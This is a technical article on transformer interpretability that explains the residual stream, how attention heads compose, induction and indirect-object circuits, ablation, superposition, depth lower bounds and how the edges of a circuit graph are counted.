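# Connectivity and sparsity in transformer circuits

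## Transformers, circuits and four meanings of sparse

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, but produces no description of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work this out, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Its explanations usually take the form of circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark.

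Whether a small part of a transformer is enough for an explanation depends on how the parts connect. The components communicate through a shared channel, so almost any of them can in principle affect almost any later one. An explanation that had to list all those connections would explain little. Much research therefore looks for sparsity, meaning few connections, but researchers use "sparse" to mean several different things.

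### The residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden row of units called neurons. Finally, the unembedding converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use to try out their methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

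Each component computes something from a vector and adds the result back, rather than replacing the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has its own stream, which at any depth is the embedding plus everything that components have added so far. The stream does no processing itself. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by the component's input weights, and "writes" to it by adding its output.

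For one token position $t$, let $x_t^0$ be the embedding, $a_t^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_t^l$ the output of that layer's MLP. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the stream holds

$$x_t^L = x_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_t^{l,h} + m_t^l\Big)$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the same sum with each layer's heads grouped together. With the heads counted separately, the sum for GPT-2 small has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Textbooks tend to obscure this sum by describing an attention layer as stacking its heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, which looks like mixing. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrix splits into one block per head, so the result is the same as if each head added its output separately.

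The unembedding is linear, so one can also apply it to each term separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses this to measure how much each component contributes directly to the score of the predicted token. A head can also contribute indirectly by changing what later components compute, but that contribution appears in the later components' terms rather than the head's.

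Before each read, the model rescales the vector, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, but the vector must still be divided by a number that depends on the whole vector. The sum above is still exact, though the effect of one term on a reader depends somewhat on all the other terms. Most accounts of circuits leave this out.

### Which components can reach which

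Depth is the first limit on connectivity, because a component can read only what earlier components have written. All the heads in a layer read the stream as it enters the layer, so none of them receives another's output. The MLP comes after them and reads the stream with their outputs already added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives this order explicitly. A head in layer 5 can therefore affect the MLP of layer 5 and everything in layers 6 and above, but not the other heads in layer 5.

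The other limit concerns position. Only attention moves information from one token position to another, and it never moves information from a later token to an earlier one. An MLP applies the same function to each position separately: it projects the vector into a wider space, typically four times as wide, passes each entry through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. A head works across positions. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, describe its work at position $i$ as a loop over every position $j$ up to and including $i$. For each $j$ the head computes an attention weight $A_{ij}$, by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$. It then adds up the "value" vectors $W_V x_j$ in proportion to those weights and writes

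$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The attention weights at each position add up to 1. The cut-off at $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which stops the model from using the words it has to predict.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the importance of attention with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. This model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot use any words further back to predict the next one. Adding MLPs would not change this, because each MLP works on one position at a time.

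These two limits determine which routes exist. For example, what the MLP of layer 3 writes at the token "Mary" can affect the MLP of layer 8 at the last token of the sentence only if at least one attention head in layers 4 to 8 carries information forward. Within a single position, the limits rule out very little. A component in layer 1 can reach a component in layer 12 directly, because what it wrote stays in the residual stream unless a later component writes something that cancels it.

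### Induction and indirect object identification

Two tasks recur in this literature. The simpler is induction, which means copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the example sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C because C followed B the first time.

Elhage and colleagues studied this in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and found that it takes two heads. At each position, a head in the first layer writes information about the previous token. A head in the second layer, the induction head, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. In the example, the stream at C contains information about the first B, which the second B matches. Only an attention head can move this information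 from one position to the next, and the induction head must be in a later layer to read it. This is called key composition; an earlier head can also alter a later head's queries or values. To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

The other task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced IOI in *Interpretability in the Wild* as a natural-language task that a simple procedure can solve. The procedure is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the score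 of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

IOI is still used as a test case, but reported figures vary. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model reached an accuracy of only 79.7%. Presumably the prompts were harder, or a correct answer required more than giving the right name a higher probability than one rival name. In Wang and colleagues' data, the right name received an average probability of only 49%, which left about half for other words.

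### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Draw every component as a node, and draw an edge from each writer to each reader that can receive its output. The result is the model's computational graph. A circuit is a subgraph of it that someone offers as the explanation of one behaviour, as the two heads above explain induction in a two-layer model. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that fact to turn attention at the last token away from "John", and others again copy the remaining name to the output. (A few work against the right answer, for reasons that remain unclear.)

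The standard way to test such a claim is ablation, which means replacing the output of a component, or what passes along an edge, with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. For example, one might ablate a head that copies "Mary" and check whether the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks. Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the replacement value gave noisy results. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, which zero also removes. They therefore used the head's average output over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. Another option is to use the value from a single different input.

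This choice affects what the circuit explains. With Wang and colleagues' averages, an ablated head's output still indicates that a name belongs in a certain place, but no longer indicates which name. Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names much better than it explains why the model produces a name at all.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything else is ablated. The IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. I would not attribute that 87% to the circuit's 26 heads alone, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running.

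Ablating all the MLPs after the first one left the model unable to do the task. Faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is minimal, meaning that no smaller circuit would do as well. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often also require that removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model destroys the behaviour.

### Superposition

Circuits of whole heads and MLPs are coarse. A finer description might use features, which are properties of the text that the model represents as directions in the stream. A stream with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

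*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in very small networks. When each feature occurred rarely enough, the network represented five features in a plane as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. These directions overlap, so a signal of strength 1 along one also registers as 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and as −0.81 along each of the other two. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together, and the overlaps can be far smaller in a space of many dimensions.

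Elhage and colleagues had already argued that large models are under pressure to do something similar. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, and all of them have to communicate through it. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts fit it well, but they can also arise when a model has enough neurons to represent each concept separately. If the hypothesis is right, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of many others, so a great many edges carry some signal.

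### Four things called sparse

| What is sparse | What there is little of | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nonzero entries in the weight matrices | The model alone |
| Activations | Units with a nonzero value while the model runs | The model and the input |
| Attention | Nonzero links from one token to another | The model and the input |
| A circuit | Edges of the computational graph that the explanation keeps | The model, the behaviour and the error one accepts |

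In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose weights are much sparser than their activations. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with 1 activation in 4. Mixture-of-experts models have the opposite pattern. They send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, so most units are inactive for any given token, but nearly all the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense.

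A model with sparse weights can still have dense attention. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, a head helps track how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole preceding context, which requires a link to every earlier token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to cut token-to-token links in an existing model by penalizing the links rather than the weight matrices. The method needs a special form of attention because ordinary softmax leaves small nonzero links that still carry information.

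A circuit can be small even where every weight is nonzero. In a toy example, two writers and one reader share a two-dimensional stream. Writer A adds $a\,(1, 1)$ and writer B adds $b\,(1, -1)$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the input. The reader sums the two entries of the stream and gets $2a$, because B's contributions cancel whatever the value of $b$. All six weights are nonzero, but the circuit for the reader's output needs only one of the two edges. If A instead adds $a\,(1, 0)$ and B adds $b\,(0, 1)$, two of the six weights are zero, but the reader gets $a + b$ and the circuit needs both edges. Zero weights may well make small circuits more likely, but they do not guarantee them.

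GPT-2 small is a real example of this. It wasn't trained to have sparse weights, and the IOI circuit uses 26 of its 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position, and most heads in the circuit matter at only one or two positions. Gao and colleagues report a circuit for closing quotation marks with 12 nodes and 9 edges, but these counts aren't directly comparable to counts of heads, because each node is a single neuron or channel and each edge is one nonzero weight. In a graph of whole components, a single edge between two heads represents tens of thousands of weights.

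## How one attention head can affect another

Whether an earlier attention head's output affects a later head depends on both heads' weights. Elhage and colleagues show this dependence by rewriting each head as two matrices.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn a 768-dimensional stream vector into 64 numbers, and its output matrix $W_O$ turns 64 numbers back into 768. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

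$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Softmax then turns the scores at position $i$ into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. (Models also divide the scores by a constant, which one can absorb into $W_{QK}$.) The value and output matrices likewise act only through their product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, so the head writes $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ at position $i$.

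The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from them. Both are 768 by 768, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so neither can have a rank above 64. The head's values therefore depend on at most 64 independent directions of the stream, and its output is confined to at most 64 dimensions. Two heads can share a stream without interacting if the later one reads only from directions that the earlier one doesn't write to.

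Because a head's QK and OV matrices work separately, the head can't represent every pattern of three tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its OV matrix receives only "keep", so it has to raise the scores of "mind" and "bay" together. This also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. They often found errors of this kind.

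### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier component computes some numbers $u$ and adds $W_{\text{out}}\,u$ to the stream, and a later component begins by multiplying the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$. The stream is a sum, so the later component receives

$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}\,u + W_{\text{in}}\,(\text{everything else})$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ the virtual weights between the two components. No intermediate layer appears in the product, so layer 1 connects to layer 12 in the same way as it connects to layer 2. In the toy example of the previous section, the reader has input weights $(1, 1)$. Its virtual weight is 2 for writer A, which writes along $(1, 1)$, and 0 for writer B, which writes along $(1, -1)$, even though none of B's own weights is zero.

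Virtual weights do not reflect cancellation by components between the two heads. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and heads that mostly attend to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They suspect that these components free up space in the residual stream. If so, the direct connection between the two heads remains, but the later head also receives the opposite signal through the cancelling component.

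### Query, key and value composition

To see how an earlier head can influence a later one, let $u_t$ be what the earlier head wrote at position $t$ and $r_t$ the rest of the stream there, so that $x_t = u_t + r_t$. The later head's attention score then splits into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$$

The first term does not involve the earlier head. The earlier head changes the query in the second term, the key in the third, and both in the fourth. It can also change what the later head moves, because $W_{OV}\,x_j = W_{OV}\,r_j + W_{OV}\,u_j$.

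| Kind of composition | Where the later head reads the earlier head's output | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | At $i$, the position the later head writes to | Which positions the later head attends to from $i$ |
| Key | At $j$, a position the later head may attend to | How much attention position $j$ receives |
| Value | At $j$ | What the later head moves from $j$ to $i$ |

The heads in the IOI circuit that turn later heads' attention away from "John" work by query composition, since they write at the last token, where the later heads form their queries.

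The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* points out that without composition, an attention-only model with several layers would be equivalent to a single layer with the same total number of heads.

In value composition, the earlier head moves information from position $k$ to $j$, and the later head moves it from $j$ to $i$. The pair behaves like one head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together fetch information from two tokens back. Query and key composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way because they change the later head's attention pattern.

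### Paths through a two-layer model

In an attention-only model with two layers, one can substitute the first layer's output into the second and multiply everything out. With $W_U$ for the unembedding and $x^0$ for the token embeddings, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U x_i^0 \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h}\, x_j^0 \;+\; \sum_{h_1,\,h_2}\sum_{k} \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ik}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, x_k^0$$

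Here $h$ runs over the heads of both layers, $h_1$ over the first layer and $h_2$ over the second. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. The second contains the paths through a single head. The third contains the virtual attention heads, which are the paths through two heads, one in each layer.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much each group of paths contributes by running a model several times with its attention patterns fixed to those of a normal run. In the first of these runs, they saved the heads' outputs but did not add them to the stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the second, they added the saved outputs to include the single-head paths, and the third also included the paths through two heads. The two-head paths reduced the model's loss only slightly. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer mattered most. Elhage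 and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

The experiment measured only value composition, so its result doesn't show that the two layers hardly interact. The formula takes the attention weights as given, but the second layer's weights $A^{h_2}$ already depend on what the first layer wrote, and fixing the patterns kept that influence in place. Finding query and key composition requires expanding the second layer's attention scores in the same way, with the embedding and every first-layer head's output on both sides of $W_{QK}$.

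### The induction circuit

Induction depends on one term of that expansion. For the sequence A B C A B, the match works out as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Token copied in by the first-layer head | none | A | B | C | A |
| Matches the query for B from position 5? | no | no | yes | no | no |

The first-layer head writes a transformed copy of the previous token, $u_j = W_{OV}^{h_1} x_{j-1}^0$. The key-composition term of the induction head's score for position $j$ is therefore

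$$(x_i^0)^\top\, W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, x_{j-1}^0$$

This compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the product of the two matrices is high when these tokens are the same, the induction head attends to position 3. Its OV matrix then reads C's own embedding from the stream at that position and raises the score of C. The key and the value come from different parts of the same vector. Without the first-layer head, a query for B could match only another B, and copying that token would predict B instead of C.

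Elhage and colleagues checked the weights for this mechanism. A matrix that maps each token mostly to itself tends to have positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In their induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive both for the matching matrix above and for the OV circuit that copies the token. They had picked these heads for strong key composition, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the check wasn't circular. They acknowledge that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. After correcting an error in their weight analysis, they also found that two of the induction heads read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, so even in this very small model the circuit was larger than the minimum needed for induction.

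Training experiments tie the connection between the layers more closely to the behaviour. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, on random sequences in which a stretch of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice. At first the model only learned which tokens were common. Then its error on the repeated stretch dropped abruptly, even when the stretch was longer and the mix of tokens was different than in training. At the same time, the directions that the first head writes aligned with those that the second head's QK matrix reads. A one-layer model trained on the same data learned only token frequencies. The timing is what we would expect if the two heads work as a circuit, but it doesn't by itself show that the alignment caused the improvement.

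A first-layer head could improve accuracy by affecting the output directly or by affecting the second layer. An ablation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separates these routes. It removed the first layer's outputs from the residual stream but gave the second layer the attention patterns and values it would have had with them. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the direct route was almost irrelevant in the trained model, although it had contributed earlier in training.

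*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs can implement basic induction. In the construction, the first head uses only the positions of the tokens and the second uses only their content. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough when the model must match the last several tokens rather than just one.

### What one layer cannot do

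Heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs, so a one-layer model can't contain the induction circuit, however many heads it has. It might still solve the task another way, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that it would have to be large. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task on every sequence of length $n$, then the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

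The proof uses the model to send messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know the bit at a position that only he knows. If only Alice can send messages, she must send at least $k$ bits. Alice and Bob build an input that alternates Bob's tokens with Alice's bits and ends in a question mark. Bob's tokens are all 0 except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, so solving induction at the end of the sequence gives him that bit.

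A head's output there is a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can compute her tokens' contribution without knowing Bob's position, because she knows the query comes from a question mark. For each head, she sends the average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, rounded to a suitable precision. This takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, Alice would have sent fewer bits than the problem requires.

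The proof allows arbitrary functions for computing the queries, keys and values and for computing the answer from the head outputs, so an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

This restriction is fairly weak for models of ordinary size. One layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads and 768 dimensions, at 16 bits, has a product of about 147,000, while GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024 tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out that such a layer could solve induction at that length. The failure of one-layer models in practice is an experimental finding about the results of training, like the one by Song and colleagues.

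Later work removes the limit on precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves a bound for a related task, applying one function to the result of another. It has to restrict the MLP that computes the answer, because with infinite precision a single head could pack the whole input into one vector for a large enough MLP to decode. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that, without an MLP, $k$ heads in one layer can't perform $k+1$ lookups in a row, however wide or precise the model is. Each head outputs a ratio of sums in which every term depends on one token, so combining $k$ heads yields products that involve at most $k$ tokens. For one head, this rules out two lookups in a row but not a single lookup, which is ordinary induction.

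### How many layers a chain of lookups needs

In the sequence *baebcabebdea*, the last token is *a*. One hop goes back to the previous *a* and lands on the token after it, *b*. A second hop goes from this *b* to the *b* before it and lands on the next token, *c*. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with one head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension. Six layers are therefore enough for 16 hops.

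The saving comes from doing the hops at all positions at once. Suppose every position already stores the location one hop away. A head in the next layer can attend to that location and copy the location stored there, which is two hops from the starting position. Another layer reaches four hops, and each further layer doubles the distance. This relies on query composition, since what earlier layers wrote at a position determines where the next head attends.

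Sanford and colleagues saw much the same behavior when they trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, using sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Many of the attention patterns matched intermediate steps of the construction. Doubling also needs attention that can reach almost anywhere in the sequence. Sanford and colleagues prove that if a model can attend only to a nearby window and to tokens at regular intervals, it needs either at least $k$ layers or a much larger size to solve the $k$-hop task.

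Strictly, it is still an open question whether full attention could work with even fewer layers. The proof that depth must grow with $\log k$ assumes that the model is narrow compared with $k$, and that $k$ grows as a power of the sequence length. It also relies on the conjecture that networks of computers with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$ to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$.

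*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) avoids such conjectures by using a task designed to prevent doubling. The model has to apply $L$ functions in sequence, but part of each later function's input comes at the end of the prompt. The causal mask hides this input from earlier positions, so they can't usefully combine the functions in advance. A model with $L+1$ layers can solve the task with very few parameters, but the size of a model with $L$ layers must grow as a power of the prompt length $n$.

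But the exponent is tiny. For two layers, the theorem requires the product of the number of heads, head dimension and precision to exceed $n^{1/256}$, which is about 1.06 for a prompt of a million tokens. The theorem shows that an extra layer matters for long enough prompts, but it puts no practical limit on any existing model. It also applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that writes intermediate results as tokens can use them as input to its first layer, and Chen and colleagues show that one layer is then enough for their task.

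### Where the linear picture breaks down

Path expansion is exact only for a simplified model with fixed attention patterns and no layer normalisation or MLPs. Each of these simplifications affects a different part of the account.

Query and key composition change attention scores, but the attention weights after softmax do not change in proportion. If a head can attend to only two positions and their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one position's score by 2 increases its weight to 0.88, but raising the score by another 2 adds only 0.10. An earlier head's effect on the weights therefore depends on what other heads contribute to the scores. A contribution that raises the scores of all positions equally has no effect on the weights. The split into four terms above is exact for the scores, but there is no matching split for the attention weights.

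The division in layer normalisation does not distort comparisons within a single read, because it scales every writer's contribution by the same factor. However, paths through different layers undergo different divisions, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes the paths' sizes hard to compare.

The MLP is the most serious obstacle, because a neuron's output for a sum of inputs isn't the sum of its outputs for each input. If a neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and one head contributes 2 and another −1, the neuron outputs 1, and there is no unique way to divide that 1 between them. One can still write the neuron's input as a sum over paths, and use virtual weights to follow its output to later components. But those paths end at the neuron and new ones start from its output, so the model's output is no longer a sum over complete paths from input to output. MLPs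 hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads use MLP outputs.

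## Drawing the connectivity graph and counting its edges

MLPs and softmax prevent an exact expansion into paths, but they don't change which components can read from which. One can therefore still draw a transformer's full computational graph and count its edges, the writer-to-reader connections. A circuit uses a subset of these edges. The count depends on both the model and how one draws the graph.

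### A two-layer model by hand

In a model with two layers, each with one head and one MLP, the nodes are the embedding, the two heads, the two MLPs and the unembedding. Each node except the unembedding has one edge to every later MLP and to the unembedding, but three to every later head, because it can affect the head's queries, keys and values separately.

| Reader | Earlier writers | Edges |
|---|---|---|
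| Head 1 | Embedding | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| MLP 1 | Embedding, head 1 | 2 |
| Head 2 | Embedding, head 1, MLP 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| MLP 2 | Embedding, head 1, MLP 1, head 2 | 4 |
| Unembedding | Embedding, both heads, both MLPs | 5 |

The graph has 23 edges in total. The basic induction circuit needs at most seven of them: the three into head 1, one from head 1 to the keys of head 2, two from the embedding to the queries and values of head 2, and one from head 2 to the unembedding.

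Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, draw the graph of a model with the same layout. With a single input for each attention block, they count 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. When they treat queries and keys as separate nodes, they get 23, the same total as above but from a different set of edges. Instead of drawing edges into the values, they split the second attention block's output into three parts, one for each writer it read from. They can do this because values pass through attention linearly once the attention weights are fixed. Each part has its own edge to MLP 2 and to the unembedding. The matching totals are a coincidence, since with a third layer the earlier convention gives 46 edges and theirs gives 59.

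### The general formula

For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a formula with four terms:

$$E = \tfrac{3}{2}L(L-1)H^2 + 2L(L+1)H + \tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1) + L(H+1) + 1$$

The first term counts edges from one head to another. There are $L(L-1)/2$ ways to pick two different layers, $H^2$ ways to pick a head from each, and three inputs to the later head. The second term counts edges between a head and either an MLP or the embedding, in whichever direction the layer order allows. The third counts edges into MLPs from the embedding or earlier MLPs, and the rest counts edges into the unembedding.

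| Edges | 2 layers, 1 head each | GPT-2 small | 40 layers, 40 heads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 3 | 28,512 | 3,744,000 |
| Between a head and an MLP or the embedding | 12 | 3,744 | 131,200 |
| Among the embedding and MLPs | 3 | 78 | 820 |
| Into the unembedding | 5 | 157 | 1,641 |
| Total | 23 | 32,491 | 3,877,661 |

The last column has the shape of CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges for this model, which matches the count in that column.

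The match doesn't show whether they counted the links inside each head, however. Bhaskar and colleagues represent each head by four nodes, for its queries, keys, values and output, and connect the first three to the fourth. Counting those internal links would add three per head and give 3,882,461, which also rounds to 3.88 million. Li and Janson leave the links out because they regard them as placeholders, not connections that could be removed independently. In GPT-2 small, including them would raise the total from 32,491 to 32,923. Differences this small hardly matter for the size of the graph, but they can matter when comparing two circuits with a few dozen edges each.

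### Why the graph is dense

GPT-2 small's graph has 158 nodes, which form 12,403 pairs. Edges connect 94% of these pairs, and the rest are pairs of heads in the same layer.

The graph has so many edges because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where all later components can read it. If each layer's output replaced the stream instead, heads could read only the MLP just before them (or the embedding, in the first layer), and each MLP could read only the heads in its own layer. Each layer of GPT-2 small would then have 36 edges into its heads and 12 into its MLP. With one edge into the unembedding, the whole model would have 577 edges. The actual graph has 56 times as many.

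These edges aren't separate wires. Since the stream is a sum, an edge is just one term in what a reader receives. In an ordinary run, all heads in a layer receive the same sum, so deleting a term from the stream would delete it for every later reader. To cut a single edge, one has to keep the earlier outputs in a list and add them up separately for each reader:

$$\text{input}_i = \sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

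Here $j$ runs over the embedding and the earlier components that $i$ can read, $y_j$ is the output of $j$, $z_{ji}$ is 1 if the edge is kept and 0 if it is cut, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the replacement value used for ablation. Bhaskar and colleagues call the list of outputs a disentangled residual stream, which takes more memory than the ordinary stream because the ordinary stream stores only the running total. Li and Janson point out that ablating a whole component is the same as cutting all of its outgoing edges, provided that each edge gets the same replacement value.

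Memory becomes a constraint as models grow, because the number of edges increases roughly with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, encountered this problem with two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. They traced the growth to outputs accumulating in the residual stream, and tried removing the long-range edges before searching for circuits. In one version, heads could read only from the current and previous layers, while MLPs could still read from all earlier ones. For a model of GPT-2 small's shape, their formula for this version gives about 12,400 edges.

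The restriction on heads usually did little harm. It lowered HuBERT's accuracy by 8 percentage points on telling consonants apart and by less than 5 on four other tasks, and raised it slightly on the sixth. Wav2Vec 2.0 did better with the restriction on four of the six tasks. But when Wei and colleagues also removed the long-range edges into MLPs, HuBERT's accuracy on consonants fell to 8.3%, from 79.4% with the full graph. Only about 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges go into MLPs, so the number of edges of a given type is a poor guide to their importance. Most of the graph's density comes from the heads' three inputs, and much of it seems dispensable, at least in these speech models.

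### How architecture changes the count

In GPT-2, each MLP reads the outputs of the heads in its own layer. Other models, such as GPT-J and the Pythia family, run the heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so both read the stream as it was at the start of the layer. This removes the edge from each head to the MLP in its layer. A model of GPT-2 small's shape would lose 12 × 12 = 144 edges, or 0.4%. The two-layer example would keep 21 of its 23 edges.

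Grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory when generating text, has a much larger effect. Each head still computes its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and the heads in a layer share 8 sets of keys and values. The formula above assumes 96 separate inputs per layer (32 each of queries, keys and values), but the model computes only 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. Drawing the shared keys and values once, rather than separately for each head, reduces the graph from 1.59 million edges to 0.81 million.

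Both graphs are legitimate, but they allow different interventions. In the smaller graph, changing the input to a set of keys affects all four heads that use those keys. In the larger graph, a researcher can change the keys for a single head by giving it a modified copy, although the model never computes separate keys for that head. A circuit from the larger graph may therefore distinguish between edges that the model can't vary independently.

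### Coarser and finer nodes

The edge count for the same model also depends on the choice of nodes. If each attention layer is a single node with a single input, GPT-2 small has 26 nodes and 325 edges, and every pair of nodes is connected. This graph is small enough to print on a page, but it can't show which of a layer's 12 heads are responsible for a behavior.

The graphs so far also ignore token positions. An edge from head A to head B stands for that connection at every position in the text, so a circuit must include it at all positions or none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives every component a separate node at each position. Most edges then connect components at the same position. Other edges represent attention. A head at the last token has links to its keys and values at "Mary", "John" and every other earlier token, so a circuit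 can include the link to one name and leave out the other.

On IOI prompts, the graph with positions has about 590,000 edges on average for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. We can roughly reproduce the GPT-2 small figure by taking a prompt of 16 tokens. It has 16 copies of the 32,491 edges, or about 520,000, and three links for each head and each pair of positions add about 52,000. The Llama-3-8B figure is about 16 times 1.59 million, which suggests that Haklay and colleagues gave each head its own keys and values.

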